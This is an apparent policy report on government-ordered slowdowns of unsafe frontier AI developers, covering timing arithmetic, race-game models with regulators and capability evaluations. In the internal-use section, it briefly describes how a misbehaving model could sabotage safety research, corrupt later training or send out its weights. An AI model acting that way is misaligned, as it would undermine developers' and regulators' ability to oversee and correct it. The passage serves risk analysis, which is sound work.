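# Government-mandated slowdown of unsafe AI developers and the problem of intervening in time

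## What a mandated slowdown is and why it must come early

A mandated slowdown is a binding government order or rule that makes an AI developer go slower, add safety measures, or both. A full pause is the most extreme form. The mandate applies to companies that build frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Its natural target is an unsafe developer, a firm that gains speed by skipping safety work that the risk of its system requires. The aim is to slow that firm to a safe pace, the fastest rate at which it can finish the needed safety work before the danger arises.

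Societies hold back other technologies fairly often. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists medical trials, nuclear energy, human cloning and early research on recombinant DNA. In the recombinant DNA case, scientists organized their own moratorium and then worked under guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. With frontier AI, the open problem is mostly timing. An order to slow down helps only if someone finds the danger and the government acts on it while some of the harm can still be prevented.

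### The stages of a frontier model

A developer first collects and cleans data, then trains a base model on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, this initial training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then refines the model with narrower data and feedback, alternating between training and testing until the results meet its specifications.

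A government has the most options before training begins. It can limit the chips available for a run, demand safety work before the run starts, or forbid a class of system. Nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist yet, but regulators cannot test it either, so they have to justify an order using forecasts and evidence from earlier models. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* nonetheless argues for intervening at this stage, partly because testing before release comes too late for some dangers. A laboratory may discover that a model is dangerous, decide against releasing it, and still lose control of a copy. Outsiders obtained Meta's LLaMA model through an unintended release. Once training is under way, a government can still order the developer to stop the run or change how it refines the model. If the developer shares the results, tests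 between rounds of refinement give the government its first direct evidence of what the model can do.

Developers usually run a trained model inside the company before anyone outside can use it. This internal use includes safety testing and ordinary work such as programming and AI research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies have disclosed about how long it lasts. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. For GPT-5, the paper reports only that an outside evaluator had three weeks with the model, so the whole internal period may have been longer. Anthropic ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on April 7.

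Serious harm is already possible at this stage. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests and model weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run a copy). Staff sometimes work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues describe how an employee or a misbehaving model could sabotage safety research, corrupt the training of later models, or send the weights out of the company, and how an insider could use the model for a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. A government can still block most of these routes by restricting which systems the model may access, requiring better security, or forbidding the model's use in AI research until adequate monitoring is in place.

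Officials may not know the model exists. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), point out that when a company uses its best model for AI research, that work shapes what it releases later and how soon, and no outsider can see it. They also find that regulations blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", which lets a model in daily operational use escape the rules. The gap could widen if companies stop releasing their most capable models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant thought companies would sell cheaper models trained from a large one that they never release, in which case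 a government that waited for the large model's release before intervening would never intervene.

The developer may next release the model to a limited group. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and at that point had no plan to sell it generally. At this stage a government can still keep the group small and use the partners' findings as evidence. General release through a paid or free service leaves the weights on the developer's own servers, so the developer can add filters, cut off a user or withdraw the model, and a government can order any of these. But withdrawal disrupts customers who have by then built the model into their work, and it can't undo what users have already done with it.

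Once a developer releases a model's weights, the parameters that make it run, for anyone to download, a government loses most of its options for intervening. Nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove the safeguards more easily and can run the model where no one monitors it. The government can still act against misuse and do what it can about the next model.

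### Why a developer may not slow down by itself

Suppose a company finds that its next model needs four more months of safety work. The company bears the full cost of the delay, in lost sales and in customers who sign with a rival. If it skips the work and something goes wrong, much of the damage falls on people who had no part in the decision, and the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Economists call a cost borne by outsiders an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a market failure, and adds that the incentive to invest in safety weakens further when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

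Liability law could in principle make developers pay for the harm their models cause, and some experts expect it to play a key role. But developers, application builders and users share responsibility for what a model does, and victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Courts also award damages only after the harm has occurred, which is of little use if the harm exceeds what the company could pay.

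Competition adds a second pressure. Even managers who would accept the losses from a delay must consider that a less careful rival will take the market and that the dangerous model will arrive anyway. According to the Centre for Future Generations, engineers had disabled an emergency brake in Uber's self-driving car before the fatal 2018 crash because they worried that the car would behave too cautiously and look worse than competitors' vehicles.

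This pressure can lead a company to abandon a promise to resist it, as Anthropic's own rules show. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that approach on February 24, 2026. In the new text, it describes a collective action problem in which the overall risk depends on every developer, and if one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A month earlier, at the World Economic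 Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both said that a somewhat slower pace would be better, as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports.

A firm that wants to go fast has every reason to blame its rivals, so its statements about competitive pressure are weak evidence of its motives. The case for compulsion hardly depends on those motives, because a binding rule that also covers the rivals relieves the pressure if it is real and removes the excuse if it is not.

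### One developer or all, slower or safer

People mean different things by "slowing down AI". Grace includes a general loss of speed (for example, when funding declines), a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. A government order against one unsafe developer is closest to the halt, but it applies to a single firm and often stops only part of its work.

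If the whole industry is paused, the regulator doesn't have to work out which firms are careless, and no domestic firm loses ground to another. But the pause also holds back careful firms because of the careless ones. Slowing a single firm is much less disruptive and removes the advantage that firm gained by skipping safety work. However, the regulator has to pick the right firm, and a formal model of the race has to allow for the chance that the regulator never catches the offender. The benefit is also small if the next firm in the race is just as careless, or if a foreign rival outside the regulator's reach is close behind.

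A standard objection, which Grace takes from the writer Scott Alexander, is that campaigns to slow AI development mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones build advanced AI first. This is a strong objection to voluntary restraint but a weaker one to an order aimed at the reckless company, provided that officials can identify that company.

Slowing a developer and adding safeguards are different measures, though they overlap. A company that tightens its security in a week on government orders barely loses speed. When nobody yet knows which safeguard would work, researchers need time more than they need a rule requiring a particular one. An order can give them that time by cutting the chips available for the next training run, or by barring the current model from AI research for some months. Many orders would both add safeguards and slow the developer,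 since a requirement to prove safety before the next step delays that step.

### The time budget

How much a government order must slow a developer depends on when the order arrives. The arithmetic that follows is an illustration made for this report.

Let *R* be the months of development, at the developer's current speed, between the moment the danger becomes detectable and the point after which intervention can no longer prevent the harm. Detection and decision together use up *d* months. Detection delay is the time until someone able to act knows of the danger, and decision delay is the time from then until an order takes effect. Let *S* be the months of safety work still needed, starting when the order takes effect. At that moment *R* − *d* months of development remain, and the developer must spread them over at least *S* months of calendar time. As a fraction of its current speed, it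 may therefore go no faster than

(*R* − *d*) / *S*.

No slowdown is needed if *R* − *d* is at least *S*. The results for *R* = 6 and *S* = 8 are as follows.

| Months used up by detection and decision (*d*) | Highest safe speed | Resulting postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | three quarters | 2 months |
| 2 | one half | 4 months |
| 5 | one eighth | 7 months |
| 6 | nothing left to slow | – |

Each month of delay lowers the permitted speed by another eighth of the original speed, so each further month removes a larger share of what is left. Going from four months of delay to five, for example, halves the permitted speed. The last column, *d* + *S* − *R*, shows how much later the developer reaches the same level of capability because of the order. It grows by one month for each month of delay. A developer that expects to face an order eventually is therefore better off if the government finds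 the danger early.

Warning time, the time from detection to the point of no return, is shorter than *R*. If detection takes four of the five months in the table's third row, the government has two months of warning at the developer's current speed. Even if it decides in one month, which would be quick for most governments, it still has to order the developer to cut its speed by seven eighths.

If the harm would come from release, and tests could first find the danger when internal use began, *R* is the length of internal use. That was about six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview. A government that needed more than six weeks to notice and decide would have acted after Mythos Preview had reached its first outside users.

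The formula assumes a good deal:

- Officials know *R* and *S*. In practice both are guesses, and an overestimate of *R* by a month or two can use up the whole margin.
- The developer's pace is steady until the order. If internal models speed up AI research by half in the meantime, two calendar months use up three months of development, and the allowed speed in the table's second row falls from one half to three eighths. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, would make this worse.
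- The developer obeys at once, and no rival reaches the same danger first.
- The harm depends on further development. If the model already in the building can do the damage, slowing its successor does nothing, and the government has to restrict the use of the existing one.
- Safety work continues at full speed while the rest slows down.

That last assumption is open to dispute. Grace records the argument that safety work is best done just before the dangerous system exists, so developers should get as close to building it as possible and then stop. On that view, a month gained early is worth less than a month gained late, because researchers don't yet have the systems they need to study. The argument has some force, but following it would require people who do not know *R* to stop at exactly the right moment.

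Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar but looser comparison. They define a gap between the consequential capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them. This gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin. The same caution applies to the fractions above.

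### The Collingridge dilemma and the opposite error

The arithmetic does not show that early detection is possible. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it usually is not (quoted at length in Croy's 1996 paper *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, someone must know that it has or will have them while it is still possible to change the technology. Collingridge thought this seldom happens. In a technology's early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

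Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but by then too much depended on the car to change it easily. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that other technologies come to rely on the first, so changing it requires changing them too.

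Frontier AI fits the pattern only partly. Control can be lost far faster than it was with cars, since one upload of open weights is enough. The dangers may be known sooner, because developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before it affects the public, though how far to trust such tests is a separate question. Liebert and Schmidt note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". For a mandated slowdown, the time budget gives a rough answer. An order is early if *d* is small compared with *R*, even when the model is nearly finished. For a model that spends six weeks in internal use, that means days or a few weeks.

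*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless. He gave up on prediction and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) adds less familiar parts of his advice, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment as it builds up. A temporary slowdown does fairly well by this standard. If the alarm was false, the government can lift the order in a day, although the developer does not get back the lost months or the customers who left. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model, by contrast, cannot be undone.

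Croy objected that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which is the knowledge Collingridge said was missing. When a goal is urgent, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable. Croy also argued that prediction comes in degrees. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. A new frontier model is more like the electric car, because regulators can study its predecessors. They are therefore not acting in complete ignorance, and Croy's objection becomes a reason to gather evidence sooner rather than to wait.

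Acting early on weak evidence can still be a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because premature rules may be useless or harmful and then hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. One of its examples is rules that apply above a set amount of computing power used in training. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, so the threshold may miss what it was meant to catch. Caution has also led to deaths in other fields. Grace's examples include the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is uncertain whether the most extreme warnings are right, but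 still leans toward acting because it judges that inaction would be extremely harmful if they are.

The time budget gives one way to compare the two errors. With the numbers above, an order after two months postpones development by four months, and an order after five months postpones it by seven. Seven early orders therefore delay development by 28 months in total, the same as four late ones. A government that acted early could be wrong in three cases out of seven and cause no more delay than one that waited and was always right. This comparison leaves out the credibility a regulator loses with each false alarm, and the chance that an order issued with only one month of development remaining comes too late to prevent the danger.

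## A race model in which the regulator slows the developer it catches

A government that can slow a careless developer may not need to do so often, because a developer that expects to be caught has less reason to skip safety work. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a simple mathematical model of an AI race that helps show how likely detection must be, and how severe the order, before safety becomes the better choice. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, added a regulator that holds a caught developer to a fraction of the safe speed. Their version has no dates, so the timing has to be added separately.

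### The race without a regulator

Two developers race to build a powerful new kind of AI, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*. A developer that does all the safety work needs *W* rounds of development. One that skips the safety work moves *s* times as fast and finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. If each round is a month, *W* is 12 and *s* is 1.5, the safe developer needs 12 months and the unsafe one needs 8.

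A developer that skips safety work runs a disaster risk *r*, the probability that it loses everything it has gained. A developer that skips the work only half the time runs half the risk. In each round, safe developers also pay a small cost *c*, and the developers share a small income *b* from their intermediate products. Neither amount matters much if the prize is large and the race is short.

Payoffs are averaged per round, so winning sooner is worth more. A developer's expected payoffs, in units of *B*/*W* and leaving out *b* and *c*, are as follows.

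| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *r*)*s* | (1 − *r*)*s*/2 |

Two safe developers each have an even chance of winning the prize. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and gets the prize *s* times as fast, if no disaster occurs. Two unsafe developers also have even chances, but they move at the higher speed and risk a disaster.

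### The dilemma zone

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − *r*)*s*/2, which means

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

With *s* = 1.5, this means a disaster risk above one third. Han and colleagues treat society as preferring safety above that level, though they measure society's preference only by the developers' combined payoffs.

What the developers actually do is a separate matter. In the model, they tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. Safety spreads more easily than recklessness if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a condition known as risk dominance. Adding up each row of the table, safety needs 1/2 + 0 to exceed (1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *r*)*s*/2, or

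*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5 the threshold is 0.78. The dilemma zone runs from one third to 0.78, where developers would be better off if all of them were safe but they race anyway. At a disaster risk of 0.5, well inside this zone, a developer with a safe rival earns 0.75 if it is unsafe and 0.5 if it is safe. With an unsafe rival, it earns 0.375 if it is unsafe and nothing if it is safe. A developer therefore earns more by skipping safety work whatever its rival does, but when both skip it, each earns 0.375 instead of the 0.5 they would earn if both were safe.

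Above the zone, the risk is high enough that developers choose to be safe without a regulator. Below it, taking the risk is the better choice in the model, because the gain in speed outweighs the expected loss. More competitors widen the zone, because a larger field is more likely to contain at least one developer that skips the safety work and wins. With five developers and the same speed advantage, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94.

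Han and colleagues also modelled developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Such retaliation sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it doesn't help in this race when the prize is large. By the time the careful developer responds, it is behind a rival that is moving at least as fast, so it can't catch up and loses the prize.

The 2019 model already contains a weak form of regulation. In each round, an unsafe developer has some chance of being exposed and losing its income *b* for that round. In a short race this has almost no effect, even if the developer also loses its income for many later rounds. A company will give up some current revenue if it still expects to win the prize, so a penalty has to reduce its chance of winning to deter it.

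In a long race, where the prize is so distant that current income matters more, developers become cautious on their own, sometimes more cautious than is good for them. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no detection, developers that copy their rivals settle on safety once the disaster risk passes 0.25, although skipping safety would give them higher combined payoffs until the risk reaches 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know whether the prize is near or far before they intervene. The rest of this section assumes that it is near.

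### Adding detection and a slowdown

In the 2023 extension, the regulator detects an unsafe developer with probability *q* and slows it to a fraction φ of a safe developer's speed. At φ = 1 the developer must slow to the safe speed, at φ = 0.5 it must slow to half that speed, and at φ = 0 it must stop.

A caught developer can still win. Against a safe rival its chance is φ/(1 + φ), which is one half at the safe pace, one third at half that pace and zero after a full stop. If both developers are unsafe and the regulator catches only one, the other takes the prize. If it catches both, neither gets anything. The payoffs become:

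| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | *q*/(1 + φ) |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*s* + *q*φ/(1 + φ) | (1 − *q*²)(1 − *r*)*s*/2 |

This table corrects several apparent misprints in Bova and colleagues. They define *p* as one minus the disaster risk, and write that safety is risk-dominant when *p* > 1/(3*s*) and socially preferable when *p* > 1/*s*. Both inequalities should be reversed. As printed, they would favor safety when disaster is unlikely, which contradicts the surrounding text and the 2019 derivation. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the later journal version, leaves them unchanged.

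The printed payoff for an unsafe developer against a safe one also lacks the factor *s*. Without it, and with no regulator, the dilemma zone would end at a risk of 0.71 instead of 0.78. One of the paper's results suggests that only the printed table omits the factor. Bova and colleagues find that at φ = 0.5 a detection rate of about 0.6 aligns developers' behavior with what society prefers. For a speed advantage of 4, society prefers safety above a risk of 0.75. Developers switch to safety at 0.76 under the corrected table, compared with 0.62 under the printed one.

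Two smaller inconsistencies concern φ. The text gives a caught developer's chance of overtaking a safe rival as φ/(φ + *s*), but the table gives it as φ/(φ + 1). The table must be right, because a safe rival moves at speed 1 and the two developers' chances must add up to one. According to a footnote, two caught developers are both stopped completely, but the table still gives them a payoff. The calculations below follow the footnote.

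### How often the regulator must catch offenders

Take *s* = 1.5, a disaster risk of 0.5 and a prize large enough that *c* can be ignored. If a caught developer must stop completely, safety is risk-dominant when

0.5 + *q* > 0.75(1 − *q*) + 0.375(1 − *q*²).

The two sides are equal at *q* = 1/3, so the regulator has to catch at least one unsafe developer in three. If it only slows the developer to the safe pace, the condition becomes

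0.5 + *q*/2 > 0.75(1 − *q*) + *q*/2 + 0.375(1 − *q*²),

and the required rate rises to 63%. Including the safety cost that the paper uses, 1% of *B*/*W*, adds one or two percentage points to these figures.

Risk dominance assumes that a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A regulator might also want to know whether a developer whose rivals are all safe would gain by cheating. When the slowdown order is mild, this test is harder to pass than risk dominance.

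| Speed allowed after detection (φ) | Detection rate for safety to be risk-dominant | Detection rate at which cheating a safe rival stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 60% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |

The last row shows that slowing a caught developer to the safe pace does little to deter it. Against a safe rival, a caught developer still has an even chance of winning, the same as if it had been safe from the start, and it does better if it isn't caught, so it loses nothing by being unsafe. The 63% figure depends on the assumption that the regulator completely stops two unsafe developers if it catches both. If they could instead share the prize at the safe pace, no detection rate below 100% would make safety risk-dominant.

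Bova and colleagues choose φ = 0.5 as a compromise. A harsher order works at lower detection rates, which they consider more realistic for a new technology, but they doubt that a government could shut a powerful company out of its market. They cite Microsoft, which lost antitrust cases and still operates in the same markets. They would reserve a complete stop for truly reckless conduct.

### When the regulator catches the developer

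Bova and colleagues do not say when in the race the regulator detects the unsafe developer. The chance φ/(1 + φ) depends only on the two developers' speeds once the order takes effect, so it suits developers that are level at that point, as if the regulator in effect caught the offender at the start. They write that a caught developer might catch up with and overtake its safe rival, but a developer that has been moving one and a half times as fast would already be ahead.

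Neither paper contains the following extension, which was worked out for this report. Suppose an order takes effect in month *t*. The unsafe developer has by then completed *st* of the *W* months' worth of development, and has *W* − *st* left to do at speed φ. Its safe rival will finish in month *W*, after another *W* − *t* months. The caught developer keeps no lead only if

φ ≤ (*W* − *st*)/(*W* − *t*).

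With *W* = 12 and *s* = 1.5:

| Month the order takes effect | Highest φ that removes the lead | Lead kept at the safe pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 month |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 months |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3 months |
| 7 | 0.3 | 3.5 months |
| 8 | product already out | 4 months |

Slowing a developer to the safe pace does not remove its lead, because both developers then move at the same speed. In the 2023 model, such a developer has even odds of winning. If the model counted that head start, the developer would win unless something else delayed it.

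Holding an unsafe developer to half speed removes its lead only if the order comes by month 6. A developer caught in month 7 and held to half speed finishes in month 10, still two months ahead of its rival. Late detection therefore reduces the share of unsafe developers that lose their lead. Suppose a regulator catches 60% of unsafe developers and holds them to half speed, but half of those orders arrive after month 6. Only 30% of unsafe developers then lose their lead. If late orders are treated as having no effect, this is just below the one third needed to deter cheating against a safe rival.

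A milder intervention would also remove the lead. By month 4 the unsafe developer has done six months' worth of development by skipping two months of safety work. If the government makes it do that work before going any further, and then lets it continue at the safe pace, it finishes in month 12, level with its rival. In general the halt has to last (*s* − 1)*t* months. Bova and colleagues come close to this when they suggest making caught companies follow "past and present safety guidance". The calculation assumes that the skipped work takes the same amount of time when done later. Some of it, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, might require retraining the model.

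A late order also leaves more of the danger in place. In the 2023 table, the disaster risk disappears as soon as the regulator catches the developer, so earlier shortcuts have no lasting effect. If the risk is instead proportional to the share of development done unsafely, a developer caught in month 4 still carries half of the original risk, or 25% in this example, and one caught in month 7 carries seven eighths, or 44%. Only slowing the later-caught developer down would deal with its unfair advantage but leave most of the danger.

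The month in the table includes both detection delay and decision delay. The same researchers later modeled part of the detection delay in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), which describes a series of tests for increasingly dangerous abilities and calculates how far AI progresses beyond a danger threshold before a test detects the crossing. In the paper's illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. Sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive take one and a half steps and have nearly a 10% chance of missing it. If the weaker tests become sparse above level 6, that chance rises to 40%. These numbers are only illustrative and the time steps have no fixed length, so they can't be used directly in the race model. But they show that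 a regulator with good tests below the threshold can still be late if it has few tests just above it.

### Paying private regulators to look

The discussion so far has taken the detection rate as given. Most of the 2023 paper is about how a government could raise it through regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one. Competition among the regulators is supposed to produce better inspection methods than a government agency would develop alone.

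In the model, a high-quality regulator detects 60% of unsafe developers but earns one unit less than a low-quality regulator, which detects none, because good inspection is expensive. The government can't directly tell the two kinds of regulator apart, but the companies can, and they may choose to be safe only when they face a high-quality one. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay for quality.

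A bounty pays the regulator for each unsafe company it catches, so the government pays only for results. This fails in the model because once the regulator becomes good at inspection, companies behave safely and there are none left to catch. The regulator then stops investing in inspection, and the companies go back to skipping safety work. The paper's bounty of 1.2 units is also too small to make good inspection worthwhile when every company is unsafe, since the expected reward of 0.72 is less than the extra cost of 1. A larger bounty would fix that, but the regulator would still stop earning it once deterrence worked.

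A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past it. When companies are safe only under good inspection, a high-quality regulator keeps its 1.2 units and comes out 0.2 ahead after the extra cost, while a low-quality regulator loses the payment and ends with nothing. Good inspection is then profitable even when there are no unsafe companies to catch. The scheme isn't perfectly stable, because if companies become safe whatever the regulator does, a low-quality regulator also keeps its payment, and companies can later start cutting corners again. The government also still needs its own inspectors to find unsafe companies that the private regulators missed.

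Bova et al. renamed the bounties "adversarial incentives" and tested how robust the results were. Paying even 20% of the total as bounties destabilized the system, but 10% did little damage. Fines for regulators that negligently let a disaster happen could drive out low-quality inspection almost entirely. But if good regulators also risked large fines, they might leave the market.

Lawmakers have begun to try similar arrangements. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Virginia has ordered a study. A California bill to protect certified developers from liability failed. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers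 under these schemes, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong.

That is a serious departure from the model, in which the government's payment makes strict inspection worthwhile. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that are likely to judge them favorably. A verifier that depends on such fees has less reason to inspect strictly and no reason to recommend an order that would make its client lose the race.

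### Over-regulation

A detection rate can also be too high. When the risk of disaster is below the dilemma zone, developers' combined payoffs are greatest if they take the risk, so a regulator that deters or slows them reduces those payoffs. Bova and colleagues call this over-regulation. They give a deliberately rough example in which language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and skipping safety work makes development about four times as fast. At that speed advantage, the dilemma zone begins at a risk of 75%, so they conclude that regulation would mostly hold back useful progress.

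They also find that a government inspecting companies directly does worse on this count than a regulatory market with vigilant incentives. A government with the same detection rate removes all unsafe behavior from the dilemma zone, but it also keeps catching and slowing companies outside the zone, where letting them run is the better outcome in the model. Private regulators tend to give up there because good inspection loses money when they can't deter the companies and don't catch enough of them to keep their payments.

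Much of this depends on who bears the losses from a disaster. In the basic model only the developer does, so a 50% risk of disaster can look worth taking. If each disaster also did the public harm equal to the value of the prize, the risk above which society prefers safety would fall by half, from 75% to 37.5% in the language model example, and a 50% risk would then call for regulation. Bova and colleagues find that regulatory markets look much better once harm to outsiders is large, for instance a fifth of the benefit society gets from having the technology as soon as possible. If that harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. Harm to outsiders is the main reason a government would slow a frontier developer, so the warning about over-regulation applies mostly to milder risks.

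### Limits of the model

A government can't use the percentages above to decide how many inspectors to hire. Nobody has measured *s* or *r* for a real developer, and *q* is hard to estimate because a regulator that deters well leaves few offenders to observe. The model also assumes that a safe developer never receives an order by mistake, so it can't be used to work out how much evidence a regulator should require before acting. Finally, it assumes that the regulator can enforce any speed it chooses and that every developer is within its reach, which is not the case when a rival works abroad.

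The model has 50 companies that learn by copying successful ones, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier AI. When Bova et al. reduced the population to ten, behavior became more erratic and inspection did less to prevent unsafe development.

The single large prize is another strong assumption. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modeling, notes that most models assume a winner-takes-all race, although several advanced AI systems may well coexist. If the company that finishes second also makes a large profit, there is less to gain from skipping safety work. But a slowdown would also hurt the offender less, so it isn't clear whether the regulator's job becomes easier.

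Real people may not respond to the disaster risk as the model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a version of the race in pairs, with the same speed advantage of 1.5. Depending on the group, a player who always chose the unsafe option faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback if they won or tied. The 60% and 90% groups, which the experiment was designed to compare, chose the unsafe option about equally often. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

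Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind and less when they were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker, and in one version of the analysis the effect of being ahead was not statistically significant. The participants were not running AI companies, and these patterns come from exploratory analyses made after the planned comparisons had found nothing.

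If developers behave similarly, a slowdown has effects that are not in the model. Stopping one company's unsafe work early could keep its rivals from following, which would make the order more valuable than it is in the payoff table. But an order that removes a company's lead can leave it behind its rivals, where it may be most tempted to cut corners. The regulator would then need to watch that company more closely after the order than before it.

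## Capability tests as early warning

How soon a slowdown order takes effect depends on how soon officials have evidence of danger. Much of that evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things. These tests take time to run, and their results can overstate or understate a model's abilities.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known series of capability tests. It measures a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. AI models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

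METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

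Here *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *H*, the chance of success is one half, averaged over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it solved a third on every attempt, failed a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

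Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at one hour. In that revision, the growth rate depended heavily on the period chosen. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The November figure, about 110 days, lies between the last two.

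The measurements are also getting harder to make. In January, METR's test set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks would help, but timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

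Tasks without a checkable answer are harder still to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

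### Growth during a delay

If the November rate continues, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) during a delay of *m* months. The last column below uses the slower 196-day doubling time for comparison.

| Delay | Growth at the November rate | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Growth at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | about 30 hours | 1.05 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 33 hours | 1.1 times |
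| 60 days | 1.5 times | 39 hours | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 48 hours | 1.4 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 153 hours | 2.6 times |

A government that decides within two weeks faces nearly the same technology it set out to regulate, but after nine months the technology is quite different, even at the slower rate of growth. This growth is in the best models available, and in practice it comes in jumps as developers build new models. A model that a developer already has does not improve while officials deliberate.

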